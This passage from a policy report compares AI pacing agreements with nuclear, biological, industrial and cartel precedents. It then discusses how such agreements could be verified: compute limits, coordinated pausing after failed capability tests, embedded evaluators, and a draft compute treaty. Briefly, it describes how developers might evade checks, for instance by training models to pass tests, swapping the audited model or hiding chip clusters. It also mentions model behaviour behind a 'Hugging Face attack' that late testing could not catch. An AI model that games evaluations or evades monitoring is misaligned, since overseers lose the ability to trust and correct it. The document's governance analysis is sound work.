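### Copying nuclear institutions

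Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would begin with unobtrusive checks, such as whether companies had published the policies they promised, and might inspect large data centres much later. A Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

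The chips would give countries a reason to join. They also go out of date quickly, so a country that broke the rules could not rely on its old stock for long. Belfield estimates that they make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect ordinary computing.

Some of this plan's assumptions have become less realistic. Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models only every year or two, but developers now release new models within months of each other. Belfield also assumed the agency would have years or decades to develop, and pointed out that the IAEA grew slowly. The IAEA had that time because a country needed years to build a bomb.

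China is a harder problem. Belfield thought an agency of the United States and its allies was more likely than one that included China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, export controls and fears of spying. Such an agency could bind every American developer and Google DeepMind in London, but no developer in China. The chip agreement would then in effect extend American export controls, and Beijing would have much the same reason to reject it as Moscow had to reject the Baruch Plan. Belfield replied that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which the existing controls did not. That is a real concession, but it becomes less valuable as Chinese companies learn to make better chips.

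According to Hatz, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If that threat were credible, both powers would be vulnerable, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union were before the main nuclear treaties. But each would have to notice the other's progress in time, and a false alarm might tempt one to attack the other's data centres.

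In the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries almost 20 years before they agreed to destroy any of their own missiles. This suggests that the United States and China might find it easier to agree first on keeping the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists and hostile states than on the pace of their own research. They could continue to compete under such an agreement. But it would probably demand more of China than of the United States, because several leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models.

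## What does history show about restraint among scientists and firms?

Physicists tried to control the military use of atomic energy before any government did. In 1939 a few of them asked rival laboratories to stop publishing work that could lead to a bomb. Their campaign is the closest historical parallel to a pacing agreement among AI developers, because they competed in a small field, many knew one another, and they could not compel anyone.

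### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to think about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew how to produce one. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on letters and interviews, he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind.

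In January 1939 Szilard heard that scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. A chain reaction would be possible if each atom that split released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. AI researchers who disagree about the probability of disaster have much the same argument today.

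On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was the only other one doing a similar experiment. Szilard explained the danger and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his uranium research but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French team announced in the journal *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

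The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. On 15 March German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold back the papers Columbia had already sent to the *Physical Review*. Fermi still disagreed but went along with the majority. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf sent a telegram to Hans Halban, a member of the French team whom he knew well. He proposed that laboratories keep sending papers to journals, so that the date would prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

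This design was clever because it let scientists keep most of the credit they competed for. The plan also spread quickly through personal contacts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

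Joliot-Curie refused, and Weart gives several reasons. He believed in open science. His team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and might lose funding for it if others published first. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Secrecy also seemed to be failing, because they had read an incorrect American news release saying that the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery. Szilard cabled that the Washington result was different and harmless. Joliot-Curie replied the same day that he would publish.

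On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, which began to support uranium research, and it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Personal ties had won a series of promises within days, but they were weakest in Paris, where they mattered most. The physicist whose support would have carried the most weight there did not believe in the plan, and the French team was thinking about industrial uses rather than the weapon Szilard foresaw.

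### The silence that held

European scientists stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued. A US government committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactor design. He had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they needed to publish to make their names. His most important success was keeping a finding about graphite secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia made the same request.

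In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him papers on fission. His committee would discuss the papers by post, release the harmless ones and show the rest to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get their original date and public credit when their papers eventually appeared. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government.

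Breit's plan resembled Szilard's of 1939 and involved mostly the same physicists. The main difference was that the German army was now defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The outside threat was therefore the main reason physicists accepted Breit's plan. It also helped that a few editors handled nearly all the important papers. AI developers release their own models, so they don't need an editor's approval.

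German physicists measured graphite too, and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is probably the most one can claim, because some German scientists realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but army officials thought pure graphite would cost too much, and the German project remained far smaller than the American one. Secrecy also misled America's British allies, who came to regard graphite as an unlikely choice.

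Withholding research can itself alert rivals. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped to make. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the allied project, so nobody can say how much the letter mattered, but Flerov's reasoning was correct. Rivals could draw a similar conclusion about an AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing.

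Szilard's campaign differs from pacing because he wanted to slow Germany down, not his own side. That same year, according to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to answer German weapons research with an American effort. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, credits the same small group of mostly foreign-born physicists with both the secrecy and the search for government money. The nearest equivalent in AI is the three American developers' cooperation against Chinese companies that copy their models.

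### Advice that a government overrode

By 1945 the physicists who developed the atomic bomb had lost control of it. That June seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German Nobel laureate James Franck, advised the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They suggested demonstrating it to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They also warned that other countries could overcome America's head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

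The government preferred the advice of four other scientists, including Fermi and Lawrence, who could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard, one of the seven scientists in Franck's group, then collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. The petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who headed the project and kept it until August. The Nuclear Museum reports that an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and that neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

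These scientists had worked together for years and still disagreed, which let officials choose the advice they liked. They had more power in 1940, when they could withhold their own papers, than after the army owned the results. Frontier developers still own their models, so their position is closer to that of the physicists in 1940. They would lose some of that power if a government took over the most advanced research.

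### Pugwash and the expert networks

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in the Canadian village of Pugwash. This was the first of the Pugwash conferences, which became the best-known example of Track II, or unofficial, dialogue. Participants attended as individuals, although Soviet delegates needed their government's permission and could rarely depart far from its policy. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its supporters credit it with preparing the ground for most of the major arms control treaties.

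Some of the Pugwash conferences' influence is well documented. At a private Pugwash meeting in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in December, offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests, so the negotiators never needed the stations.

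The influence of private talks on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is harder to establish. From 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the same argument when American officials made it in June 1967. His government later accepted limits, but by then the United States was planning its own defence system, which gave Moscow another reason to want them.

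Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that American strategists and scientists formed an epistemic community, developed the main ideas of arms control before the government adopted them, and passed them on to Soviet experts. He shows convincingly that the ideas came first, but it is harder to show that they changed Soviet thinking. Matthew Evangelista looked for evidence of this in Soviet documents and interviews for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He found that private contacts did affect Soviet decisions on nuclear testing and missile defence, and that their effect depended on each country's political structure. Few Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, but a leader whom they persuaded could act at once. American scientists could reach officials more easily but had more trouble turning their proposals into policy, because many other people could block them.

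Evangelista's argument fits an episode from 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that summer American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, made the project possible. It showed that the Soviet Union would admit American monitors, more than a year before the INF Treaty provided for official ones, but it did not persuade the United States to join the Soviet pause in testing.

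In the best-documented cases, scientists gave governments a practical way to check whether promises were kept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to do similar work. They point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements such as neutron counts, while methods for examining the inside of AI models are not yet good enough to convince all experts. Shared expertise helped the Cold War scientists find common ground, but their governments acted when they already had their own reasons to want a deal.

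### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists imposed a pause on themselves in 1974, and it seems to have worked. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague called to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

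In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the key technique, were among the signatories. Cohen asked scientists who wanted his materials to promise not to use them for dangerous work.

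About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned these rules into detailed guidelines in 1976. A scientist who ignored them could lose funding.

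Nobody has found a breach of the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Personal ties probably mattered more here than in any other case, because the field was small and its leaders were giving up their own experiments. But the request was modest, since the full pause lasted about seven months, left most biology untouched, and came with a clear plan for ending it. Almost everyone involved worked in a university or a public institute, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

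Scientists found it harder to comply with the genetic engineering guidelines that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference once they had commercial interests. In 1977 a team at the University of California in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, admitted using material that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and started again. Genentech, which Herbert Boyer co-founded in 1976, avoided most of the restrictions by building its insulin gene from chemicals, since the guidelines covered only natural DNA. Soviet scientists also attended Asilomar, but they had no power over their government's secret weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

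### How nuclear plant operators police one another

Companies with valuable products to protect have sometimes restrained one another for much longer than seven months. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the National Academies, eight senior executives formed a committee in April to direct the industry's response. They could do so quickly because the electricity companies already had a trade association. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

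INPO's system interested the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how it worked at the 66 American nuclear sites of the time:

1. **Inspection.** Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site. A third were permanent INPO staff. The others came from the industry, but not from the company under inspection.
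2. **Grading.** INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, and INPO had given none since the late 1980s.
3. **Peer pressure.** Once a year INPO's president read out every grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
4. **Insurance.** The industry's own insurance company charged less for plants with good grades. It would probably have stopped covering a company that left INPO.

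US nuclear power companies funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors, which is small compared with the cost of an accident.

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why competitors would submit to this. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. "The industry knows we sink or swim together", one executive told Claims Journal (2010). Rees found that each company had operated in isolation before the accident. The companies then deliberately built ties between their executives because they shared an interest, and those ties gave the annual meeting its force.

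A regulator also backed INPO. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, stresses that INPO had no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had that authority and could close a plant.

### Peach Bottom

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure and legal power worked together. TMIA's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a local campaign group, quotes INPO's finding in December 1984 of "clear evidence of declining performance", though the problems were already longstanding. INPO sent more inspectors and letters over the next two years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to satisfy it.

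In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric wrote a recovery plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) condemned as seriously flawed. In January 1988 INPO's president told the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president resigned in early February, and other executives lost their jobs. Three Mile Island Alert reports that the shutdown had by then cost the company $58 million.

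INPO spotted the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings did not bring down the management until the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power, but this timing supports a more modest conclusion. The NRC had not imposed a penalty in 1985 when one of its own inspectors saw an operator dozing. INPO knew more and had higher standards, but the NRC had the power to cost the company money.

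American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is uncertain how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific faults, which is better evidence of its influence. But neither INPO nor the NRC prevented acid from eating almost through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found the damage in 2002.

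Critics feared that the regulator relied too heavily on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did find that the agency had reduced one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

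INPO also kept its reports secret, arguing that companies would be less honest if the public could read them. Over two years, the NRC published about 180 safety notices and decided not to publish about 12 others, roughly 6 percent of the total, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. An AI equivalent of INPO would face the same choice between candor from companies and disclosure to the public, and AI developers have more secrets to protect than nuclear companies do.

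### Where peer pressure was not enough

Some of the companies that policed their nuclear plants carefully were careless with coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. The industry opposed regulation and offered a voluntary plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In December 2008 a dam at a power station in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO. The same organisation behaved very differently when an accident did not threaten its competitors and no regulator was ready to act.

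*Changing Business as Usual* gives another example from banking. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it fundamentally flawed, after several of the banks had failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

The chemical industry created a scheme called Responsible Care after a leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Member companies promise to keep improving their safety, and executives press laggards to do better. *Changing Business as Usual* cites research that credits this pressure with the scheme's success. But in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared pollution from American chemical companies inside and outside the scheme and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. At that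 time the scheme had no outside inspections and had never expelled a company, so a careless company could join and benefit from the other members' reputation.

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the nuclear industry extended INPO's methods to other countries. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants and share reports of accidents. This is encouraging for cooperation between American and Chinese AI developers, because Soviet and Western engineers exchanged safety information while their countries still aimed missiles at each other. However, their governments allowed the exchange, and the operators were not competing with one another for customers.

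No worldwide regulator or common insurer backs the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), and its inspections were voluntary at first. The Japanese company TEPCO was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Members then agreed to inspections at least every four years and expanded them to cover emergency planning and some aspects of plant design.

Frontier developers have a weaker common interest than the nuclear operators had. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so one could help another without losing customers, and a safer plant usually ran for more hours and earned more. AI developers compete for the same customers. After the Hugging Face breach, no regulator closed the other laboratories. INPO has never asked its members to produce less electricity. INPO's history is therefore good evidence that AI developers could inspect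 one another's safety practices, but weak evidence that they could slow down together.

### How long do cartels last?

Companies that agree to produce less are usually trying to raise prices. Such cartels are illegal in most countries and work against the public interest, but they are the best-measured example of rivals limiting competition without a court to enforce the deal. Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. That average is misleading, because many cartels collapse within a year while others last a decade or more.

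Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and changing market conditions are bigger problems for cartels than cheating, though cheating does destroy some. A cartel's high prices attract companies outside it. When demand shifts or one member grows faster than the others, the agreed market shares no longer seem fair, and the members have to bargain again. A pacing agreement among American developers would have both problems, since Chinese developers could gain on them, and a breakthrough at one laboratory could suddenly make the agreed limits seem unfair.

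Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels were much less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, a company that sold more than its share had to buy from one that had sold less. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This may still be consistent with repeated-game theory, in which a threat that works never has to be carried out. Cartels already in trouble may also punish more because they have more cheating to punish.

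The same study found that changes in a company's own patience affected how long a cartel lasted, while general interest rates did not. A company close to bankruptcy cares little about profits in five years. In the same way, an AI developer that was running out of money or about to lose its place among the leaders would be the most likely to defect. Compensation might help keep it in the agreement. Szilard similarly suggested paying young physicists for the papers they could not publish.

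Government pressure also affects how long cartels last. International cartels became much more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities pursued them harder, so a pacing agreement with legal protection might last longer than a cartel. But cartel members profit from restraint immediately, whereas developers that slowed down would usually lose revenue. The data are also limited to cartels that researchers know about. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, by most estimates, authorities discover between 10 and 33 percent of cartels. The undiscovered ones may be better at keeping their agreements.

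### Chemical firms and drug firms

Governments wrote the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but companies influenced whether those treaties provided for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors visit private chemical factories. The main American industry association supported the convention, advised the negotiators, and offered factories for trial inspections. Partly because of this, the treaty protects trade secrets. For example, a company can cover equipment or limit where inspectors go if it shows by other means that it is complying.

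Chemical companies had several reasons to help. Bhopal had damaged their reputation, and so had reports that Iraq made poison gas with materials from Western suppliers. They did not want to make chemical weapons. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate hesitated in 1997, the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

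American drug companies opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, though they accepted that inspectors might investigate a serious accusation. An inspector who took a sample from a production tank might carry away the microbe used to make an expensive medicine. Even a false accusation of making germ weapons could also ruin a company's reputation. The proposed inspection system offered the companies little in return, because their competitors in countries that stayed outside it would not have faced trade restrictions for staying out. The companies' opposition was only one reason the United States rejected the system in 2001. Officials also wanted to protect secret research on defences against germ weapons, and doubted that inspections would catch cheating.

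Commercial interests can explain why one industry helped and the other resisted, but personal ties cannot, because both industries had close professional networks. Frontier developers have damaged reputations to repair, like the chemical companies of the 1980s, but a rival would gain even more from a stolen model than from a stolen microbe. Developers would have more reason to accept inspectors under a treaty that protected their models and restricted sales of advanced chips to companies in countries that refused to join.

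## How could each kind of agreement be checked and enforced?

Suppose frontier developers promise not to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, for the next six months. That limit is roughly five times the usual estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies could make this promise to one another, or the United States and China could make it and impose it on their companies. Either way, somebody has to detect a breach early enough for the others to respond.

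Under the assumptions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a company could exceed the limit in about 12 days with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or in just under four months with 10,000. It would then need more time to refine and test the model before selling it, so rivals with no inside information might learn of the breach only after the six months had ended. Even then, they would have to infer it from the model's abilities, and the company could claim that those came from better algorithms.

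### A pause that begins with a failed test

A six-month limit starts and ends on fixed dates, whatever the models turn out to be capable of. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers should instead stop when a model proves dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. **Testing.** Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
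2. **One developer pauses.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, does the same with similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. **The others pause.** Other developers hear about the result and stop work on their own similar models.
4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
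5. **Resumption.** Developers restart the work only when they have met a safety standard, which might be stricter than the original test.

Developers in the scheme would also have to stop releasing open-weight frontier models.

This kind of pause is easier to justify than a fixed one because it responds to evidence of danger, but it is harder to check. An engineer with the right records can add up FLOP, while deciding whether a model has failed a test requires judgement. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes that judgement.

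| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Main penalty for carrying on | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public, with help from whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Payment under a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Action under the audit contracts | The auditor |
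| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor best balanced safety with what companies might accept, and they wanted governments to require pauses eventually. They also recommended that the Frontier Model Forum make pausing a condition of membership, which it is not known to have done.

Companies could abuse any agreement that depends on tests. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the resulting pause would let it catch up, and a leader might exaggerate a danger to delay its rivals. A developer could also train a model to pass the tests, or show the auditor one version and release another. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released differed from the one outside evaluators had examined. An auditor could prevent a swap by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and comparing it with the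 released model's, although developers often update models after release.

A company that stopped its largest training runs could still improve its algorithms on small ones. Alaga and Schuett warn that the company's capabilities might jump when the pause ended. The same could happen after a six-month compute limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could detect a breach sooner, because they can see what a company is doing before it releases anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo Research now does embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the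 conclusion, but the argument applies strongly to a compute limit, because an evaluator cannot tell from the finished model alone how much compute went into it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the verification a compute limit would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some information relevant to safety, including details of its compute and training, because competitors or criminals could use it. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their conclusions. Under a six-month promise, METR could confirm that no training run had passed 10^26 FLOP without revealing the size of the largest.

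Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Middle-tier evaluators see less but may publish without permission. Lowest-tier evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A company could suppress an awkward finding from a lowest-tier evaluator, so rivals should not rely on such an evaluator to report a breach.

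OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research's part involves six people for four months, too short to cover a six-month limit. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. The accord does not require outside auditors to work inside a company.

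These arrangements partly fill the role of the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals could do the job. ARC Evals has since become METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company is known to have authorised METR to warn the other about a failed test, and neither has promised to pause if it receives such a warning.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess, because an evaluator that could lose a large customer by reporting a breach has a reason to look less closely. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in it or depend on it financially. Yet it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran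 a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

Another objection is that there are too few evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. Krell is probably right about a general safety assessment. Checking one number is a much smaller job, and six people might manage it if the company gave them complete records of its chips and training runs. Their main difficulty would be detecting chips missing from those records, such as a cluster rented through a partner.

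### What could the other companies do?

Employees might know about a missing cluster. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies let staff report breaches to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. California's SB 53 already protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Breaking a private promise to rivals would not necessarily involve either, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. A breach might violate the Act if the company had written the promise into the safety framework that the Act requires it to follow. But the Act's fines are small for a frontier developer, and a company can amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

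A contract could make the penalty larger. If cheating were worth $3 billion to a company and its rivals had a 50 percent chance of proving it, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue to make them large enough. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it, and rivals might struggle to prove losses of billions. A court that found the agreement violated competition law would not enforce it at all. Courts are also reluctant to order a company to keep a promise when it can pay damages instead, so a rich developer might break the agreement and pay the penalty to gain a lead.

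Other developers could exclude a company that breaks an agreement from the Frontier Model Forum and stop sharing safety information with it. This would hurt the company, but it would also leave its models more vulnerable to attack. Cloud providers could penalise it more heavily by writing pauses into their terms of service and cutting off customers that break them, as Alaga and Schuett propose. That would be a serious threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their compute, but a weak one to Google and xAI, which have large data centres of their own.

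Bad publicity is the quickest penalty and the hardest to predict. A company caught breaking a safety promise might lose staff, customers and the goodwill of officials, but it might also have a much better model to sell. Alaga and Schuett expect public pressure to fade if pauses are rare, and to matter less when a new model is very profitable. The other developers could resume training too, but that would give up the safety benefit they were trying to protect.

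### A treaty on compute

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence for as long as it remains unsafe, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto on an executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

The treaty's limits are far stricter than the one in the six-month promise. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the promise's 10^26 limit and less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only approved methods. It may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model. Scher and colleagues chose these numbers cautiously because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training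 it, and they call them guesses that need more study.

Governments could enforce a higher limit, such as 10^26 FLOP, with the same machinery:

1. **Declare existing chips.** Each country has 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. Companies may keep owning the chips.
2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China's own chip industry is growing, however.
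3. **Check what the chips do.** Inspectors and cameras stay on site. They measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result.
4. **Investigate suspicions.** Countries share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

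At a declared data centre, inspectors might notice a forbidden training run within hours or days. But the 120 days allowed for declaring chips would take up about two-thirds of a six-month limit, so governments would have to build the system before the six months began. An agreement between companies could start sooner, because some evaluators already work inside two of the companies.

Another weakness is that either country could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because all members of the executive council must approve inspections and at first the only members are the United States and China. The draft partly addresses this by letting both countries use their own satellites and spies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. Still, the INF Treaty let each superpower inspect the other's declared sites at short notice without asking permission each time.

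### Small sites and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues think the size and power consumption of a data centre with 100,000 H100s make it hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table applies their assumptions about chip speed to the limit of 10^26 FLOP.

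| H100-equivalent chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Compute available in six months | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | Easily |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | With difficulty |

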